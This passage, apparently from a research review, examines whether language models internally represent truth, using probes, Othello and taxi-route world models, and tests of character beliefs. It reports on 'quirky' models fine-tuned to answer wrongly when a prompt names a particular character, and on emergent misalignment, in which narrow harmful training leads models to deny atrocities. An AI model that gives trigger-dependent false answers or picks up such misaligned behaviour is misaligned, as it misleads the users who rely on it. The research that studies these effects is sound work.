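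They also examined Pythia-6.9B, a base model whose developer, EleutherAI, published copies saved throughout its training. Each test had four factual statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model's top prediction for the final word was correct, how well a probe could distinguish true contexts from false ones, and how much more uncertain the model was after a false context, measured as a difference in entropy.

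| Training step | Correct final word | Probe score (0.5 is chance) | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

Both the probe score and the extra uncertainty kept rising after memorisation had slowed. But the phases overlapped, perhaps because new facts kept appearing throughout training. The experiments also found no sign that normalisation produced the truth direction in Pythia, where the direction emerged gradually over many layers. They therefore support the claim that base models respond to the truthfulness of their context, but not the claim that they do so through the mechanism found in the small network.

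### Truth as the most frequent answer

In these artificial data, the "true" attribute of a subject is just the one that appears with it most often, and the network has no other evidence of which attribute is true. If the data usually paired "capital of France" with "Rome", the network would learn to treat "Rome" as true and "Paris" as a mistake.

Both sides of the dispute can therefore claim support from this work. To detect a false pair, the network has to compare the current text with an answer it has stored from all the other texts, and that answer doesn't change with the speaker. The network is therefore doing more than simulating whoever is writing, as the argument for one shared model of reality predicts. But the stored answer is no better than the corpus it comes from. It could equally be the pooled human opinion that the commenter on the Chinchilla experiments suggested as a fallback.

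The experiment also cannot show whether a network relies on how common a claim is or on how well other evidence supports it. The false attributes are random, so the same mistake rarely recurs, whereas human mistakes are often popular, like the mirror superstition. If most documents in a corpus repeated such myths, a network that relied on how common claims are would classify an accurate page correcting ten of them as a run of false statements. A fairer test would include a popular error that conflicts with other evidence in the data, such as the saying about lightning, which the repair records contradict.

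### Truthfulness as a trait of certain writers

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis builds on the earlier persona hypothesis. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggested that truthful writers share recognisable features. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, share a formal style and many beliefs. A model can group such writers into a "truthful persona", infer from the context whether the current writer belongs to it, and answer accordingly. On this account, a truth direction mainly represents what kind of writer produced the text.

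Joshi and colleagues first tested this on Alpaca, a post-trained model. They trained probes on its activations as it read TruthfulQA questions, before it answered. The probes predicted better than chance whether the answer would be truthful, which suggests that the question's style or assumptions had already influenced the kind of answer Alpaca would give.

Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. According to an automatic judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4%. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 9.8%. Training on ordinary question-and-answer datasets didn't produce an improvement, so practice with the format can't explain the result. However, they note that many of the questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, a pattern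 a model could learn without distinguishing true from false. On a separate set of misconceptions, human judges found that the share rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. It fell much more clearly, to 30.7%, after training on false answers.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch, with no post-training, on arithmetic written by invented agents. Each line names an agent and gives an equation with an unfamiliar operator. Every operator has two possible meanings, and the researchers chose one at random as the true one. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, a truthful agent usually gives 5 as the answer for 3 and 2, while an untruthful one usually gives 1.

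In one version of the data, some agents were truthful about nearly everything and others about almost nothing. In another, each agent was truthful about some operators and not others, so there was no truthful group. The researchers then had the network predict how agents would use an operator that the training data never showed them using. With a truthful group, the network predicted that an agent who had been truthful about three operators would be truthful about the fourth, and that an untruthful agent would be wrong about it. Without one, it predicted that even the most truthful agent would give the false answer, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about that operator.

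The network also represented answers that the current agent would not give. For the least truthful agent, probes read the true answer from the activations with 93% accuracy and the false one with 96%. For the most truthful agent, the figures were 100% and 79%. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. The network seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that suited the agent. Shared machinery with adjustments for each speaker fits these results better than separate simulated people do.

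The probing experiments don't show that the network had a concept of truth. Their data contained two truthful agents and two untruthful ones, and the true meanings were arbitrary. If the researchers had swapped the names "true" and "false", the network would have had the same kind of data to learn from. It could learn that two groups disagreed, but not which group was right. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features behind a truthful persona might be spurious.

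Ravfogel and colleagues removed the agents' names and any differences in style, and a truth direction still appeared. So a network can represent whether a statement matches the rest of its data without recognising the writer's style. Real text contains clues from both style and consistency with other text, and a truth direction in a base model could depend on either.

### An Othello board that the network never saw

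The experiments on truth are designed so that the true answers are also the frequent ones. Board games allow a cleaner test of whether a network represents the situation a text describes, because the rules determine that situation and no one's opinion affects it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move turns over any opposing discs trapped between two of the player's own. The network received only lists of moves, with each square represented by a token. The training data did not include the rules, the grid layout of the squares, or any picture of the board.

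After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. A model trained on the remaining games had an error rate of 0.02%.

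Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the colour of the disc on each square. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, only slightly less often than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on the untrained network. The researchers also altered the activations until a probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using information about the discs' colours to predict moves.

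*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later reported that linear probes work well if they classify each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, rather than by whether it is black or white. The original linear probes had missed this simpler representation because the network represented the board differently from how researchers had labelled it. This is a small example of the translation problem that ARC described, and it was easy to solve here because the researchers knew the true state of every square.

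Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and repeated the test. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board and had very similar learned features.

Othello-GPT shows that predicting tokens can lead a network to represent something that the tokens never describe. The random games had no players whose beliefs it could have simulated. A defender of the simulator view can reply that the board, like the thermometer in the weather station, is part of the process that produces the text. If simulation includes modeling that process, the simulator view doesn't conflict with the network having a model of the world.

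### Beliefs about a hidden process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks represent estimates of a process's state when they can't observe it directly. The researchers generated text from hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and produce a token at each move. A predictor sees only the tokens, and its best summary of them is a belief state, a probability for each hidden state.

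One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is 0 or 1 at random. An observer starting at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. If the first token is 0, it is either the fixed 0 or a random token. The fixed 0 is twice as likely, because a random token is 0 only half the time, so the probability that the fixed 1 comes next is two thirds. If the next token is 1, it must be the fixed 1, because a random token is always followed by the fixed 0. The observer then knows that the token after it will be random.

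The general rule for updating a belief state $\eta$ after a token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing $x$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The bottom of the fraction makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Different belief states can give the same prediction for the next token. In the 0, 1, R pattern, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next both before the observer has seen any tokens and after the sequence 0, 1. But after 0, 1, the observer also knows that the token after next will be 0. A predictor that kept only the probabilities for the next token would lose this information and predict the following token less accurately.

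Shai and colleagues trained a network on a process with three hidden states whose belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. They looked for a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle, and the map they found closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states so that the states no longer matched the texts, the pattern collapsed towards the centre.

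Another process produced two random bits followed by a third that was 1 if those differed and 0 otherwise. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations closely matched those between the belief states ($R^2=0.95$), but not those between the next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers. A probe that reads only one layer could miss a pooled opinion for the same reason.

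This theory fits the simulator view as well as the world-model view. Shai and colleagues point out that different users in the training data can be treated as separate parts of one large process. A predictor must then infer which user is writing and what state that user is in. This setup closely resembles the mathematical form of the simulator view, in which text comes from a mixture of processes. But the theory applies equally whether the hidden state is a storyteller's mood or the number of cookies on a plate.

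It also limits what a network can be expected to learn. Infinitely many hidden processes can produce exactly the same text, so Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn the states of the smallest one, in which two states differ only if they lead to different probabilities for future text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) likewise argues that a model never learns a distinction that doesn't help it predict tokens. Both points support the narrower version of the commenter's argument, which is about facts that don't affect the text.

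The experiments were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. They showed that the networks represent belief states, but didn't test how the networks update them. For natural language, the full set of belief states would have more dimensions than a network has activations at a layer, so a base model could keep only a compressed version, and the theory doesn't specify what the model would leave out.

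### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

A network can also predict very well while representing its world badly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that always gives every column the same probability represents nothing about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

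In their main experiment, they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between pairs of intersections in Manhattan, without giving them a map. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that imitated the effects of traffic, and a third from random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal turn, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs.

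Vafa and colleagues then checked whether each network had a coherent map. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same directions from there on. If the routes reach different intersections, the network should identify directions that are possible from one but not the other. The last two columns of the table give the results.

| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Same place treated as the same | Differences between places recognised |
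|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Imitating traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The maps that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets in impossible positions and flyovers that don't exist, although the probe results alone would suggest that all three networks tracked the current location. The flaws also affected performance. When random detours replaced 1% of the turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% detours it fell to 8%. The network trained on random walks was hardly affected at either level.

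Othello showed a similar contrast. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the tests almost perfectly. When two sequences of moves led to the same board, it scored 98%, while the version trained on championship games scored 0%. With detours in 10% of moves, the random-game version completed 97% of games legally and the championship version only 5%. The quality of play may not be the main reason for this gap, because there were 20 million random games and only about 112,000 championship games. But quantity alone doesn't explain the taxi results, since the network trained on imitated traffic had about ten times as many routes as the one trained on shortest routes and was no more coherent overall.

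People write for a purpose, just as championship players move for a purpose, so human text may leave out many of the unusual situations that would force a network to form a coherent picture. Much larger models can show the same weakness. GPT-4, a post-trained model, solved all of the researchers' seating puzzles when the clues determined a single arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them consistently only 21% of the time.

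*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes can make a world model look sounder than it is, and cites work that found Othello-GPT's world model to be fragmented. One weakness of the taxi experiment is that its results depend on the probability threshold above which the network is counted as allowing a turn. The paper proposes a test that avoids this weakness.

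Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would apply what it had learned about the world to a new task. They trained one on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. The network still predicted other forces poorly, although one that had learned Newton's laws should have needed little help to do so. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the solar systems the researchers used.

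This is a stricter test than probing for information. A network may represent a planet's position and speed accurately without computing a force, since its original training didn't require it to. It might similarly contain the evidence for a medical discovery without having inferred the conclusion.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues found that networks learning a new Othello task tended to treat two boards alike if they had the same legal next moves, even when the discs were in different places. If base models behave similarly, they may group claims by what people usually write next more readily than by whether the claims are true. A truth direction could then work well on familiar statements but fail where the usual continuation is false.

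## Whether internal states separate the truth from what a character believes

In most of a base model's training text, the true statement is also the one the writer believes and the one most likely to come next. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones could therefore be tracking truth, the writer's belief, or likelihood. Researchers can find out which by testing the probe on cases where these differ, such as a true statement with an unlikely ending or a mistaken speaker's answer.

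### True statements and likely text

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction in three LLaMA-2 models, which, judging by their names, are base models. They used templates to generate thousands of simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They also added "not" to the statements about cities and Spanish words, because Levinstein and Herrmann had found that earlier probes failed on negations.

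Truth and likelihood also diverge in negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives France a higher probability than any other country, though France would make the statement false. The correlation between truth and the model's log probability was 0.95 for the plain statements about Spanish words and −0.89 for the negated ones.

For comparison, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on non-factual text that ended in the most likely or the hundredth most likely token. This probe did well on the plain Spanish statements but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be improbable. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred better between topics, especially when the training data paired statements with their opposites. On the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the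 plain Spanish statements.

True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent simpler properties, such as how closely two words are associated. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

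To test whether the models used these directions, the researchers showed them two Spanish statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third with no label. They then added a direction to the activations at the end of the third statement. The simplest direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, $\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-$. They measured its effect on false statements as

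$$\frac{PD^-_*-PD^-}{PD^+-PD^-}.$$

Here $PD$ is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. The superscript shows whether the statements are true or false, and the star marks the result after the intervention. A value of 0 means the intervention has no effect, and 1 means it makes the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction computed from city statements and their negations scored 0.85, and 0.97 when the researchers subtracted it to make true statements look false. A direction found by logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52 in the same two tests, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

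The control gave a less clear result in this experiment. The direction computed from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, even though it predicted truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suspect this happened because truth and likelihood nearly coincide for the plain Spanish statements. The evidence that the models represent more than likelihood therefore comes mainly from the negated statements.

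*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes an experiment that shifted Llama 2 13B's representations of premises towards "false". The probe's score then fell for conclusions that followed from the premises and rose for conclusions that contradicted them, so the model seems to use the probe's direction to draw inferences. But the score also depended on what the text had already asserted, which complicates the earlier results. An instruction-tuned model was especially likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflicted with its own evaluation.

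Truth may also be less prominent than the early plots suggested. In Marks and Tegmark's plots, true and false statements separated along the two directions of greatest variation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) covers a wider range of claims, including moral judgments and facts about fiction, such as that Peter Pan can fly. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that received most of these claims in a chat format, true and false claims were mixed along the most prominent directions. Methods that look for the largest source of variation would miss a less prominent truth direction.

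### Models trained to give one character wrong answers

The statements in *The Geometry of Truth* have no speaker, so they can't show whether a model separates the truth from what a speaker believes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a speaker who is wrong in a known way. They took eight pretrained models (six from the Pythia family, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B) and fine-tuned each one separately on 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training data gave the correct answer when the prompt contained the name Alice, and the answer that a particular mistake would produce when it contained the name Bob. On the addition questions, for example, Bob raises the first digit of the correct sum by one, so he rejects 21 + 32 = 53 and accepts 21 + 32 = 63.

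Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts the model gives the correct answer, so a probe could learn to predict either the correct answer or the model's output. On Bob's prompts the two differ. Probes on the middle layers mostly still predicted the correct answer, while some probes on later layers predicted the model's output instead.

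The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true example above a random false one. They compared this score with a floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts:

$$\text{share of gap recovered}=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, because people may be able to check only the easy answers of a very capable model. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, which is 75% of the gap when calculated from unrounded scores.

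One possible explanation is that the models needed the correct answer to work out Bob's. They needed it for addition, but not for the other tasks in the table, which gives the best method's results on the harder questions.

| Task | How Bob answers | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Adds one to the first digit of the correct sum | 81% |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Checks whether its longitude is east of Greenwich | 92% |
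| Is this review positive? | Looks for words from a list of positive words | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Looks for negation words in the second sentence | 86% |

The networks therefore represented correct answers even when they didn't need them to give Bob's answers. The result was weaker for science questions, at 40%, and meaningless for capital cities and book authors, because the models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes on those topics. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on average when the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on both characters' questions.

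These experiments are less informative about base models than they seem, because the researchers added Bob's mistakes after pretraining. By then the network could already add numbers and judge reviews. It may have been easiest for the network to learn the mistakes by keeping those computations and changing only how later layers used them. The main fine-tuning method, LoRA, may have encouraged this because it makes small, constrained changes to the weights. When the researchers let all the weights change, the best method's result on harder questions fell from 76% to 69% in the models they compared. But that training also started from a network that could already find many of the right answers. A base model encounters mistaken writers throughout its training, and it may never learn the correct answer to a question that only they discuss.

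The small networks that Joshi and colleagues trained from scratch are closer to a base model because their training data included both truthful and untruthful agents. Probes could also recover both answers from these networks, although which answer counted as true was arbitrary.

Tests on the quirky models also can't show whether a probe has found the truth or a character's beliefs. Fine-tuning taught the models that Alice is always right, so a probe that finds the correct answer in Bob's prompts may be finding what Alice would say.

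### What changes inside a model that plays a role

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied characters with a whole outlook instead of one artificial mistake. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic characters typical of an era. For each character, they collected false claims the character would have believed, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether, and false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They trained truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and rescaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

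They gave the models these characters in several ways. The lightest methods were describing the character in the prompt and supplying up to 32 biographical questions and answers that hinted at the person's identity. A stronger method was fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. The most thorough method, Open Character Training, starts with a written description of the character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trains the model on the character's descriptions of itself.

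For comparison, the researchers also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Besides probe scores, they measured behaviour in two tests. In one, they presented a false claim as the model's own earlier statement, replied that many experts disagreed, and checked whether the model stood by it. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct.

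| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A prompt alone made Llama identify itself as the character every time, but neither prompting nor ordinary fine-tuning changed the model's representation of truth much. When challenged, the fine-tuned models often withdrew a false claim but kept speaking as the character.

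The figure for Open Character Training comes from layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-format text in Llama. At layer 56, where the probe did transfer, the figure was 0.201. After Open Character Training, Llama was also more likely to deny modern facts that the character's era had rejected. The most thorough role-play therefore seems to have changed more than how the model speaks.

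Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes how the model connects harm, authority and truth more generally. Emergent misalignment produced a larger shift even when they trained the characters on as many examples as the misaligned models, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

However, this comparison is between different kinds of claims, since the 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, not claims about the aether. If the probe responds partly to approval, its score might rise on such endorsements without any change in what the model represents as fact. Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction, to a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original, where 1 means no rotation. But Open Character Training rotated it further,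 to 0.40, and raised scores less, so rotation alone is not a good measure of how far a model's beliefs have changed.

Sturgeon and colleagues did not test any base models. Their main models were Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct and Qwen 3 8B-Instruct, and their "base model" is the same post-trained model before persona training. Unlike a true base model, a post-trained model has a default speaker, the assistant, whose beliefs might persist while the model plays Darwin. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on claims that both versions believed. These beliefs measured as more stable after instruction tuning in 77.8% of comparisons, so the separation found in role-play may be weaker in a base model.

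### Stories in which a character is mistaken

Unlike a model playing Darwin, a model reading a story has to track the characters from outside. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tested this tracking with stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A colleague then swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other.

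The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They trained one set of probes to detect whether the statement was true in the story, and another to detect whether the main character believed it. Each probe used the activations of one of Mistral-7B-Instruct's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes for the character's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but were more than 80% accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers.

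Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations of two post-trained models towards states in which the character believes a false statement. This raised Mistral's accuracy on questions about mistaken characters from 33% to 66%, but lowered it from 95% to 85% for characters who had seen what happened. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, accuracy for mistaken characters rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. The representations affected the answers, but in DeepSeek the intervention may mostly have made the model more likely to call characters mistaken.

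Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended this kind of probing to models of different sizes and training methods. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence that representations of beliefs improve with model size and instruction tuning. Irrelevant details of the prompt can change how a model represents a character's belief, while its representation of the facts is fairly stable. This difference is consistent with a network that first represents the situation and then derives the characters' beliefs from it, but it could also mean that beliefs are harder to track.

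Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how three post-trained models track what characters know. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The network marks the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, and links each drink to its character and container. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the network first retrieves a pointer to the second drink, and later layers use that pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

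The researchers tested this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct by copying in activations from another story, in which Carla came first and filled her container with tea. When they copied the activations at the last token of the prompt from layers 34 to 52, the model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". "Beer" is wrong for both stories, but a pointer to the first drink would retrieve it from the original story. Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". If the story states that one character can see the other, the model uses another marker to look up what the other character did.

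The network therefore seems to record each event once and then compute who knows about it, as the argument for a single model of reality predicts. But in the main stories, a character who can't see an action is ignorant rather than mistaken, so the correct answer is "unknown". The researchers also examined only stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested models on mistaken beliefs, such as Anna believing a cup is blue when it is red. The models could answer correctly about both Anna's belief and the cup's real colour. Their representation of each colour didn't indicate whether it was a belief or a fact. The models distinguished the two by how they retrieved a colour when they reached the question. A probe that read only the stored colours could therefore miss the distinction,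 even in a model that always answered correctly. The study used Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, whose names don't indicate post-training.

The behaviour of base models also provides evidence. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested Pythia and OLMo-2 models at different stages of training. The models did better than chance on questions about mistaken characters only if they were large enough and had trained on enough text, and this ability appeared late in pretraining. They generally learned to track the actual situation earlier and more accurately than what characters believed about it. Post-training helped most with stories that left the character's mistake implicit.

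Even the models' picture of the situation was not fully coherent. In every story, one character knew where an object was. When Rivière and colleagues asked OLMo-2 13B about this character, its answers also depended on what the other character knew, and on whether the text used verbs like "thinks", which don't imply that what follows is true. Neither would affect the answers of a network that cleanly separated facts from beliefs.

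These experiments support the claim that a model can represent facts that no character believes, although most of the direct evidence comes from post-trained models. A defender of the simulator view can still attribute the facts to a simulated narrator, because Zhu and colleagues defined them as what an all-knowing spectator would believe. Stories with a mistaken narrator would be a harder test. A child might describe a magician vanishing from a box and mention a draught from below the stage, without realising there was a trapdoor. If the model represented the trapdoor, a defender could not attribute that knowledge to the narrator, but could still attribute it to the author.

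### The truth or what informed people would say

Just as a truth probe could track what the narrator holds true in fiction, outside fiction it could track what an informed writer would say, because its training labels nearly always match what such a writer would say. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't separate truth from common belief or from what educated people believe. The role-play study has the same limitation, because its labels contrast a character's beliefs with the modern consensus.

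The objection that a probe may detect informed opinion instead of truth is stronger than the objection that it detects likely text, which negated statements can test. When the prompt names Bob or Darwin, a probe for informed opinion and a probe for truth should both still detect the modern answer. Shifting the activations along the informed-opinion direction should also change the model's answers, because the model has to represent what informed writers think to predict what they write.

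One result from the role-play study may fit the objection. After ordinary fine-tuning, the false claims that historical characters believed averaged 0.43 on the probe's scale. Fine-tuning had raised their scores by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average of 0 for false statements. The probe may be detecting that well-informed people once accepted these claims. But Sturgeon and colleagues note that the claims also sound plausible, which could produce the same scores.

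A probe could also be reading the model's own judgment, which may be wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that truth probes predict whether a model will retract an incorrect answer, and suggests that the probes detect what the model believes rather than what is true. If so, a probe that rates a popular error as true doesn't show that the model is repeating popular opinion, since the model may believe the error itself.

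To separate truth from informed opinion, an experiment needs false claims that informed people believe but that the training text contains evidence against. Such claims are easiest to arrange in an artificial corpus. Suppose its expert writers are right about almost everything but all believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice, while its repair records show the same towers being struck repeatedly. Researchers could train one network on this corpus and another on a copy with the tower names in the records shuffled, which removes the evidence about repeated strikes. They would then train a truth probe for each network, using only facts the experts get right, and apply it to the claim about lightning.

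A probe for expert opinion should rate the claim as true in both networks. A probe for truth should rate it as false in the network trained on the original records, but not in the one trained on the shuffled records. The test would need many such claims, because a probe might rate any single claim as false by chance.

The researchers could then shift the network's representation of the claim towards "true" and look at what it predicts next. If the direction represents how the world is, the network should predict fewer repeated strikes in later repair records. If the direction represents only expert opinion, the network's predictions of what experts write should change, but its predictions of the records should not.

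With a real base model, researchers would need expert claims that new findings overturned after the model's training data ended, even though that data already contained evidence against them. They would also need similar claims that held up, to check that the probe doesn't reject expert opinion at random. A positive result would be strong evidence that the model represents something other than the views of informed writers. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have put the evidence together.

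Even a positive result would not settle whether the belief belongs to the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat this partly as a question about behaviour. They gave language models 16 prompts about each case, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, and tried to predict the answers from a single number representing the model's degree of belief. This worked well for the most capable models. They propose comparing these estimates across a model, a single conversation and a persona to see which has the belief. In a base model, researchers could estimate beliefs separately from documents by an expert, a novelist and a schoolchild. If one estimate for each fact, plus a fixed adjustment for each kind of writer, predicted all three equally well, this would be evidence for a common store of beliefs, though perhaps only beliefs the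 model learned from informed people.

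## Whether internal states hold more than the model's answers show

If a base model has latent knowledge, its activations should sometimes yield a better answer than its output. To test this, researchers ask a model a set of questions, train a probe to pick out the right answers from the activations, and compare the probe's accuracy with the model's. *Cognitive Dissonance* reports a typical result, in which the model is right about 70% of the time and the probe about 75%. This gap does not by itself show that the model knows the truth on the extra 5% of questions and says something false anyway.

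These totals allow other explanations. Out of 100 questions, the model and the probe could both be right on 70, with the probe alone right on another 5. Or both could be right on 55, with the model alone right on 15 and the probe alone on 20. The two methods would then make different mistakes, and the probe's correct answers would not simply be the model's plus some that the model withheld. The probe has also been trained on labelled examples of what the experimenter counts as correct, while the model must infer this from the prompt.

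### How the choice of output score can create a gap

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to determine a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In cloze scoring, the researcher appends each option to the question separately, without listing the others, and records the probability of the option's text. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options as A, B, C and so on, and the model's answer is the letter with the highest probability.

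Cloze scoring measures how likely a writer is to give an answer in exactly those words, which depends on much besides truth. Suppose the true answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and a false one has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.1. The log probabilities add up to −6.9 for the true answer and −4.6 for the false one, so the false answer scores higher. If the researcher divides by the number of tokens, the averages are −0.7 and −2.3, and the true answer scores higher. A probe that picks the true answer would therefore improve on the first score but not the second, even though the network is the same.

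In a third method, called P(True), the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability of the word "True". The method works only if the researcher reads that probability at the right point in the model's output. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that a widely available implementation reads it where the model usually writes a letter instead. For Qwen3-4B, the resulting score ranked correct answers above incorrect ones only 42% of the time on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 19% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Chance is 50% on both. Almost any probe would appear to find hidden knowledge when compared with such a weak baseline.

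A model's internal states can hold information that its answers don't show, even when the answers are read correctly. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a post-trained Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time and was right on exactly half of them, but a probe of its internal states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time.

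However, while the model always preferred "YES", it did so more strongly when the conclusion was valid. For example, if the log-odds of "YES" are 6 for a valid conclusion and 4 for an invalid one, the model answers "YES" to both, but a threshold of 5 would separate them. Valid conclusions had higher log-odds than invalid ones 89% of the time. Moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without using its activations. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mostly by shifting the log-odds, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's ranking was only 0.8 percentage points better than the output's.

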